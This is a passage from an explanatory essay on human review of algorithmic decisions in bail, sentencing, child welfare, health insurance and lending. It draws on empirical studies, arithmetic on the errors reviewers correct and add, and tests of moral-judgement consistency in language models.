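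Gujarat's auditors also differ from most subjects in psychologists' studies of self-serving judgement. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas the forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them probably believed their own scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better incentives can stop deliberate misreporting, but weaker evidence that they can correct a reviewer who has persuaded himself that a refusal is fair.

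Banks would also find it harder to check their reviewers, because no instrument can measure whether an illness excuses a missed payment, whereas the engineers could measure the same chimney again. A bank could ask a second reviewer to decide a random fifth of the files without seeing the first decision, and pay reviewers more when the two agree. But if both reviewers favour the bank, they'll agree and both collect the bonus, so the second reviewer would need to be as independent as the college engineers were.

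### How to compare a judge with an algorithm

A bank can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so its records contain repayment outcomes only for those it approved. Researchers call these selective outcomes, and they make it hard to tell whether a reviewer's overrides were right.

The same problem arises with bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant may stay free before trial. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15%) miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those, and 8 of them missed court or were rearrested. She detained the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 10% (8 of 80), if none of those 10 would have missed court or been rearrested, to 22.5% (18 of 80), if all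 of them would have, so we can't tell whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

An earlier version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large eastern US city between 2016 and 2020. Under two extreme assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way to narrow this range. The 2023 version describes the method in detail and reports the same main results.

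To estimate how defendants below a given risk score would have behaved if the algorithm had released them all, the researchers used the fact that judges worked in rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at about the same time came before a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance, so the judges should have had similar defendants on average. Some judges released nearly all of the defendants with low risk scores, which shows how those defendants behave when free. For each cutoff on the risk scale, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff.

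Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the 80%. Without this step, a judge who simply prefers to release more people might look like a bad predictor of misconduct.

### Most overrides made bail decisions worse

Judges received a one-page report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

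Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. These shares are uncertain; the 90% has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly range from almost none to about a fifth.

Even without the algorithm, the averages suggest that the judges detained defendants who were less likely to misbehave than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. For every 100 defendants, that is about 13 cases of misconduct under the judges' decisions and 15 if everyone were released. Detaining 17 people therefore prevented only one or two cases, which implies that roughly 9% of the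 detained defendants would have misbehaved. This last figure is rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

The result depends on having the right estimate for the detained defendants. But it does not depend mainly on extrapolating in a straight line. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm in this city was a simple points system, but it predicted misconduct nearly as well as more sophisticated models did. Other cities may have worse algorithms. In a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk score, replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made decisions less accurate.

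### What the better judges did differently

The better judges differed from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also tended to hold an out-of-state address against a defendant, although it predicted little. The more accurate judges generally produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

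The less accurate judges were also less consistent. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores. No detectable fall in misconduct justified this increase.

A city would struggle to select the better judges by background, because years of experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict who was good at overriding the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group, but this could be chance. The researchers tested eight characteristics, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant. Past performance was a better predictor. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse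 in the second half.

Bail judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge rarely asked the defendant anything. A reviewer who reads a medical letter and talks to the applicant may learn much more than these judges did, including things the software doesn't have, but may not use that information as the better judges did.

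### When the judge's own job is at stake

Elected judges have a personal reason to avoid decisions that could embarrass them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the public gained little from the extra detentions.

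An approaching election is not a morally relevant difference between two defendants, so this is some of the clearest evidence that officials treat similar people differently when their own interests change. It comes from real decisions about people's freedom. It also complicates the idea that reviewers should follow the machine more, because these judges apparently did so because it was safer for them.

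Judges have good reason to worry more about releasing someone who reoffends than about locking up someone who would not have. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), many judges said in interviews that the first mistake has worse consequences for them. It may end up in the newspapers, while nobody ever learns about the second.

An algorithm can reduce this pressure as well as add to it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without recommendations to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, separately from any effect of the information in the risk scores. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong.

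The same imbalance exists in lending. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the customer defaults, the bank's records attribute the default to him. If he upholds a refusal and the applicant would have repaid, no record shows the mistake. Selective outcomes are therefore a problem for reviewers as well as researchers, because a reviewer who gets feedback on only one kind of mistake learns to refuse.

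### Leniency towards the young in Virginia

The law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it made sense to count riskier choices as errors. Sentencing judges may consider other aims, so an override can be defensible even if it makes predictions worse.

Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, and it used the score to recommend which ones to divert to another punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

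The score did affect the judges' decisions. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for diversion, who should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

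One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but judges have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for leniency. The researchers compared the change after Virginia introduced the score with what would have happened if judges had always obeyed it:

| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the score |
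|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | Up 4 points | Up 15 points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

A study that evaluated these overrides only by reoffending would count most of the leniency as error. Many people would say the judges were right, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. A judge who applies that view to every young offender is consistent, even if the algorithm predicts reoffending better. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated how many prediction errors judges make, because it counted some of these choices as errors.

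Judges also treated defendants differently in ways that are much harder to justify. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) compares defendants who had the same risk score in the programme's early years. The middle column below adjusts for the score and a few personal details, such as sex and employment. The last column also adjusts for the sentence that state guidelines recommended, the judge, and a second risk score that Stevenson and Doleac built.

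| Defendants | Sentence at the same risk score | After further adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
| Young | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |

The percentages are converted from regression results on a logarithmic scale. The 13% gap isn't necessarily all due to discrimination, because prosecutors and judges may have known things about these cases that the data omit. But race cannot justify a longer sentence, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for many of the factors that could. Judges' discretion allowed them to be lenient with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants.

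The effect of introducing the score on racial gaps is less clear. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that it widened them across Virginia, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Albright likewise found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, and traced this to differences in how often judges followed the recommendations. This can happen even if no judge treats the races differently. If a judge who mostly sees white defendants follows nine of ten lenient recommendations, and a judge who mostly sees Black defendants follows five, Black defendants will benefit less overall.

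Virginia's score was also not very accurate, so judges who overrode it were discarding little information. When one person who reoffended was paired at random with one who didn't, the person who reoffended had the higher score only about 58% of the time. The researchers also built a more elaborate model, which was right 59% of the time.

Later research is more favourable to following such advice. According to Tulane University, a researcher named Ho concluded that following AI recommendations in sentencing reduces both incarceration and reoffending. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Virginia results. Even if the advice helps when judges follow it, introducing it may change little if they often don't.

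### Child welfare staff and miscalculated scores

The best evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls reporting suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. An algorithm shows them a risk score for each call. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

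De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The researchers could test this because they could later work out the correct scores. When two calls had the same displayed score but the correct score for one was much lower, staff treated them differently.

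*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by the same three researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), extends this work by using the fault to study what they call corrective overrides. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) report that introducing the algorithm did not change racial and socioeconomic disparities, but that these disparities were much smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions alone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another study of call screeners in Pennsylvania that reached a similar conclusion about Black and white children. The screeners considered each family's situation as a whole and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

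The staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. Suppose the system failed to count a family's earlier contacts with the child welfare agency, but a screener could see them in the file. If she always gave weight to earlier contacts, her decision would be closer to the correct score than to the one on the screen, even if she had never doubted the software. Screeners protected families by using information other than the score.

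This may be why the Pennsylvania staff look better than most of the bail judges. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, while the judges mostly worked from a single page that already contained the algorithm's recommendation. The studies also used different tests. In the child welfare research, an override is good if it moves the decision towards the correct score, but a correct score can still be a poor prediction for a particular child. The bail study used what released defendants did. A smaller racial gap in investigations is also not automatically fairer, because fairness depends on which children were in danger.

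A bank reviewer who sees only an applicant's score cannot find out that the software has counted the same missed payment twice, however fair-minded he is. A reviewer who sees her file might notice the error.

### Refusals in bulk at a health insurer

Access to a file is little use if the reviewer doesn't open it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States, and it saves money each time it refuses to pay for treatment. A system called PxDx compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company would cover for a given diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to one of Cigna's doctors to be refused on medical grounds.

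According to company records obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. If so, the doctors had the authority to override the system but made no decisions about individual patients that could be judged for consistency.

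Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the check takes place after treatment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill. In a second ProPublica investigation in 2024, a former Cigna medical director alleged that managers tracked how quickly doctors handled cases and put speed before careful decisions. If she is right, the doctors had a personal reason to leave files unopened, and their employer also gained when they did. Cigna denied that it rewarded doctors for refusing claims.

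Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had used an algorithm instead of the medical review it had promised them. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna had done what the patients alleged.

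Several states have since passed laws about who may refuse care. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant medical issues may refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. An AI system may not do so. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity and to use independent judgement rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

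Arizona's wording addresses the problem at Cigna more directly, since doctors there were already signing the refusals. But a regulator can't tell from a signature whether a doctor exercised independent judgement. It could ask for records of how long each doctor had the file open, which would at least expose reviews lasting 1.2 seconds. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security and let organisations shift responsibility for an algorithm's harm onto the people who operate it. An insurer could satisfy a weak law by hiring more doctors to sign refusals, then blame those doctors for them.

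Appeals also suffer from selective outcomes, so they are a poor guide to how many refusals are wrong. Patients are suing another large insurer, UnitedHealth, over an algorithm that it allegedly used to cut short nursing care for elderly people. They say that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. The people who appeal may have the strongest cases, or relatives with the time to fight. A regulator could learn far more by adopting the method the researchers used in Gujarat and paying independent doctors to decide a random sample of refusals again.

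## When an inconsistent reviewer still improves decisions

An organisation could have independent people decide a random sample of cases again, then count how many of the machine's mistakes its reviewers had corrected and how many new mistakes they had introduced. Those two counts matter more than whether the reviewers are consistent.

The argument for distrusting human review is roughly that people judge similar cases differently, especially when they have something to gain, so they must get some cases wrong. On this view, we can't rely on them to correct a machine and would do better to let its decision stand.

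The evidence supports the claim that people judge moral questions inconsistently. If a question has a right answer, a reviewer who decides two identical files differently must be wrong about at least one of them. But he can still improve decisions overall, if he corrects more of the machine's mistakes than he adds. The argument against using inconsistent reviewers also rests on the assumptions that machines judge moral questions more consistently than people do and that accuracy is the only reason to have a reviewer.

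### Mistakes corrected and mistakes added

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that he overturns a right one. Then:

errors after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the mistakes he misses and the second is the right decisions he spoils. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *h* is 60% and *f* is 5%, and that he reviews 1,000 decisions by each of two machines:

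| Per 1,000 decisions (illustration) | Machine with 10% errors | Machine with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions he misses | 40 | 8 |
| Right decisions he overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong after review | 85 | 57 |

The same reviewer cuts the first machine's error rate from 10% to 8.5% but raises the second's from 2% to 5.7%. He is equally skilled in both cases, but the better machine gives him fewer mistakes to correct and more right decisions to spoil. Review reduces errors only if the machine's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*h* + *f*), where *h* is the share of wrong decisions he corrects and *f* is the share of right decisions he spoils. For him, that threshold is about 7.7%.

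Someone who overturned decisions by rolling a die would overturn wrong and right ones at the same rate (*h* = *f*), and would help only if the machine was wrong more than half the time. So a reviewer needs some ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County seem to have had this ability, since they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but most of the bail judges apparently lacked it.

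Noise affects close calls most, as the kidney studies showed. A loan reviewer who wavers over whether an illness excuses three missed payments may still notice every time the software counts one payment twice. He will be useful if most of the software's mistakes are that obvious, but may do little better than chance if most are close calls.

The effect of review also depends on which decisions reach the reviewer. Suppose the machine is wrong 20 times in 1,000, and 50 applicants ask for a review, 10 of whom the machine has wrongly refused. The reviewer corrects 6 of those 10 decisions and wrongly changes 2 of the other 40, so the total number of errors falls from 20 to 16. If he reviewed all 1,000 decisions, it would rise to 57. These figures are again only an illustration, but they show that a right to request a review can be worth having even where reviewing every decision would do harm,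 although it helps only the people who ask.

A bank could estimate *h* and *f* by slipping some old files, already judged by independent people, into the queue. It would have to repeat this whenever it replaced the software, because a reviewer who improved the old version's decisions might make the new version's worse.

This assumes that somebody can say what counts as an error. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses a hiring system whose maker considers it fair as long as each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the maker's standard, although inviting one more woman would make the two rates equal. The reviewer or his supervisor will often have to decide whether it actually is unfair, and it is unclear whether the maker's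 standard binds them. Two reviewers with different standards would each count some of the other's corrections as mistakes.

### Several reviewers and a shared interest

A bank can reduce noise by having several people decide the same file. If three reviewers each err 15% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06, or about 6%

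Errors caused by a shared interest do not average out in this way. Suppose a bonus leads all three reviewers to the same wrong decision on 10% of files, and they err independently on the rest, so that each is wrong on 15% of files overall. Their majority decision is then wrong on about 11% of files, and even a hundred such reviewers could not get below 10%. Both examples are hypothetical, and real reviewers probably fall somewhere between them.

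Reviewers can share a bias even when no shared bonus encourages it. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans how fair it would be for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as prior offences, age and race. People on the left and right ranked the eight in much the same order, but those on the left generally considered using them less fair. Ratings also varied with personal experience of similar decisions. If a bank picks three reviewers with the same politics and background, they may agree only because they are alike.

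Pointing out disagreement can also reduce it. In an experiment reported in *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. Some reviewed them one by one, while others were shown pairs of apartments that an algorithm had picked because they had ranked the two in the opposite order from most people. Those shown pairs changed more of their estimates, and their final estimates were more accurate and closer to one another's. Advice from a machine that predicted the prices had a stronger effect, but the pairs can be picked without knowing the right price. A bank could therefore use them for questions without a known answer, such as how much an illness should count.

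However, the method pulls people towards the majority. That improved accuracy in the experiment, where most people's comparisons were presumably a decent guide to prices. If most of a bank's reviewers favour the bank, the method would teach the rest to do the same. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept that variation between people can carry useful information about their moral views and experience, and recommend reducing it only where consistency is desirable.

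A reviewer can also reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more one-sided. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 100 loans and wrongly grants 100. A reviewer corrects 20% of the wrong refusals and 80% of the wrong grants, and changes no correct decisions. That leaves 80 wrong refusals and 20 wrong grants, so the reviewer has halved the errors, but there are now four wrong refusals for every wrong grant. The bank may be pleased with this result, because it loses money on wrong grants. It may even have built the same preference into its software. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank whose credit model rules out risky borrowers even if this excludes some safe ones.

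In this illustration, the reviewer still helps wrongly refused applicants, since 20 of them get their loans. But they can complain that he would have corrected four times as many mistakes if the mistakes had cost the bank money. If he reviewed only refusals, at the applicants' request, his bias toward the bank would make him less useful to them, but it could not turn an approval into a refusal.

He may not notice the pattern himself, because he sees one file at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes dividing oversight among three groups of people. In its hiring example, one group checks individual cases for problems, such as software that may have misheard an applicant's strong accent in a video interview. A second tracks how the ratings of different groups of applicants change over time, and a third assesses whether the problems the others report are really unfair. In a bank, the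 second group could count corrected refusals and corrected grants separately. It would need to be independent of the people whose results it checks, as the auditors in Gujarat became when the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues, without relying on moral inconsistency, that none of these approaches offers reliable protection.

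A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a token employee. Most studies find that people who have the power to override an algorithm use it badly. The policies that call for meaningful human involvement don't define it, though they suggest that the reviewer should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider everything relevant. Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. People who see a risk score also give risk more weight without realising it.

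Green also worries that human oversight lets organisations shift blame to the people who use an algorithm. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the people who used it. He argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

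Green proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work, and get public approval. His argument therefore does not support removing reviewers while keeping the software.

If a machine errs 2% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if he overturns fewer than about 1.2% of its correct decisions. Few people could be that careful, and a more accurate machine would require even more care.

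Another of Green's reasons is weaker, because a reviewer can be a worse predictor than the machine and still improve its decisions. Green argues that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to do the harder job of checking them. But suppose a machine gets 10 files in 100 wrong and a reviewer would get 15 wrong on his own. If he overturns a decision only when he finds something specific, such as a payment counted twice, he might correct three mistakes and add one, leaving eight. The reviewer helps because he has information the machine lacks and leaves its other decisions alone.

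Sterz and colleagues replied to Green in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They accept that training reviewers or showing them the system's confidence level has had inconsistent effects, but they read the research as mixed. In certain tasks, for instance, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from options the system proposed. They argue that somebody has to work out what makes oversight effective, since legislators keep requiring it to be. They propose the four conditions described at the start, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

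The four conditions help explain why reviewers fail. Many of the bail judges had causal power but little epistemic access, since they mostly worked from one page. But a reviewer could meet all four conditions and still decide a close call differently next week. Consistency is not one of the conditions, and judging from the arithmetic, a reviewer can probably improve decisions without it.

This reply shows that oversight can work, which Green does not entirely deny. He says that whether it improves decisions is an open empirical question, and he cites evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Green wants organisations to show that their reviewers help before using the software, and the bail judges' record since he wrote makes that a reasonable demand.

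Some researchers would rather improve the reviewer's judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) ran guided discussions with a company, a group of researchers and a university class. Each participant wrote down the most serious risk of an AI system and a recommendation, then read them aloud while the others took notes. This may well make people more attentive, but the participants did not review any decisions, so the pilots can't show whether *h* rises or *f* falls. The order of the cases still affected moral philosophers despite their years of training, which gives little reason for confidence that such exercises would help.

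### Whether machines are more consistent

An ordinary credit-scoring program gives the same record the same score every time, which no reviewer can match. But the program can't consider a letter about an illness unless someone has turned the letter into data. A language model can read the letter, so a bank might use one instead of an employee to review refusals. Tests published in 2026 found that such models can also be unstable, though all the tests used models older than today's best.

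Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. When a model judged the identical text three times, its verdicts were not all the same for 4–13% of the conflicts, depending on the model. The researchers then changed the text or the instructions:

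| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The model explains first and gives its verdict second | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, but in the separate field for standing instructions | 22.5% |
| No instructions to give a verdict | 55.0% |

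The last figure probably overstates the instability, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice, and even human coders often disagreed about which verdict the advice implied. This problem does not affect the figures for the other changes to the instructions. Models designed to reason at length were not much more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

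Like people, the models were least consistent in close calls. When a model's original verdict was that nobody was at fault, editing the text changed the verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when the original verdict was that the other person in the story was at fault. A human reviewer and a language model may therefore be unreliable on the same files, in which case replacing one with the other would achieve less than a bank might hope.

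In a stricter test, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) asked 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, about 14 dilemmas, wording each both as "They should do this" and as "They should not do this". A model that disagrees with both statements is inconsistent unless it considers the action permissible but not required. Human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses.

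Four small models that anyone can download accepted the proposed action 24% of the time when the statement said "should", but rejected the prohibition 77% of the time when it said "should not". Forcing a model to agree or disagree exaggerates such swings, as the coders' results showed. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement among the models still fell from 73% to 59% when the word "not" appeared. Financial dilemmas produced about twice as much instability as medical ones, though there were only two dilemmas in each field.

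*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026) compared 300 managers with three models from 2024 on workplace dilemmas, varying details such as whether the employees facing dismissal had names. Whether the managers or the models varied more depended on the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. The managers scored 0.42 for variation, while the models scored 0.26 at a low temperature, 0.41 at a medium one and 0.49 at a high one. The human figure deserves little weight because the study's description of its design contradicts itself. Each manager supposedly answered 20 dilemmas but saw only one version of each of 15. The effect of temperature on the models is still plausible.

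A bank could lower a model's temperature and get nearly the same answer every time it submitted the same file. This would not fix the model's sensitivity to wording, because Elkins and Chun found that removing the randomness did not make the models less sensitive to "not". A model that reacts to how applicants describe their circumstances will consistently favour those who describe them in a particular way. That is closer to bias than to noise, so averaging repeated answers won't remove it.

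Greater consistency does not necessarily mean better judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, judged which were best, and learned from the results. In a separate test, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of the ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

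The model became more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. When researchers presented a conflict from each person's side in turn, it favoured whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44% against 45%). It accepted a user's slanted description of a problem slightly more often, and chose the right moral for a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. Showing the untrained model four examples made its answers depend even less on the order of the options, but it then accepted slanted descriptions 29% of the time. If a bank used such a model to review refusals, the model might consistently favour whichever side had written the summary.

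Consistency alone isn't enough to choose between a person and a language model as a reviewer. A bank could give both the same files and compare how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones each overturns, and whom their mistakes hurt.

### Accountability, respect and a hearing

Even if the machine did better in that comparison, there might still be reasons to have a human reviewer. The most familiar is that a person can answer for the decision. An employee who has to explain a refusal to the applicant can't just say that the score was too low. But he can answer only for what he was able to change. If the bank bought faulty software and gave him three minutes per file, holding him accountable protects the managers who made those choices, which is Green's point about Detroit.

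Susienka gives a reason for keeping decisions with people that would apply even if the machine always agreed with human experts. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties to the particular people whose lives they affect. She argues that someone facing a life sentence, or refusal of a life-saving treatment, is entitled to a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for them and takes responsibility for it. Leaving the decision to software denies them that respect and gradually erodes decision-makers' ability to make such judgements.

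Her argument supports a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and she would let public debate settle which ones. A mortgage might qualify, but a phone contract probably wouldn't. The argument doesn't justify doctors signing refusals in batches, since they never consider what a refusal means for the patient. It also doesn't settle how many extra mistakes are acceptable for the sake of respectful decisions. An applicant wrongly refused by a considerate reviewer might reasonably have preferred a machine that got it right.

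A hearing is easier to defend because it can improve the decision as well as show respect. An applicant who explains her illness may tell the reviewer something that isn't in the data. But a hearing doesn't strictly require a human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the people involved got a hearing before the AI judge, and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Part of what people want from a human judge may therefore be the chance to speak and to understand the result.

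### Public trust after minimal review

People are also more likely to accept a decision if they think the procedure is legitimate, and consistency can help it seem legitimate. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) describes the University of Portsmouth study in which most participants preferred an algorithm to a person for dividing earnings. Participants tolerated divisions that followed a fairness ideal other than their own, and reacted worst to those that followed no recognisable ideal. A reviewer who follows no discernible principle might provoke the same reaction, but a loan applicant sees only her own result, so she can't tell whether the reviewer followed one.

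*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether human review makes automated decisions seem fair. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants considered the purely algorithmic decisions less fair than the human ones. Adding a human with the final say removed this gap, even when that person barely scrutinised the recommendation.

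The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. According to an earlier abstract of the research, Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), the researchers varied the scrutiny by having the judge conduct either a thorough or a brief review.

Participants might reasonably have thought that even a brief look by a judge was better than none. They could not know whether the judge would catch a mistake, and they had no personal stake in the outcome. Still, their answers show that perceived fairness is a poor guide to the quality of review. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

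If the public considers a brief review as fair as a thorough one, an organisation has little reason to pay for the thorough one. A bank could win the same approval by giving its reviewers one minute per file instead of thirty, and asking customers whether they trust the process would not reveal the difference.
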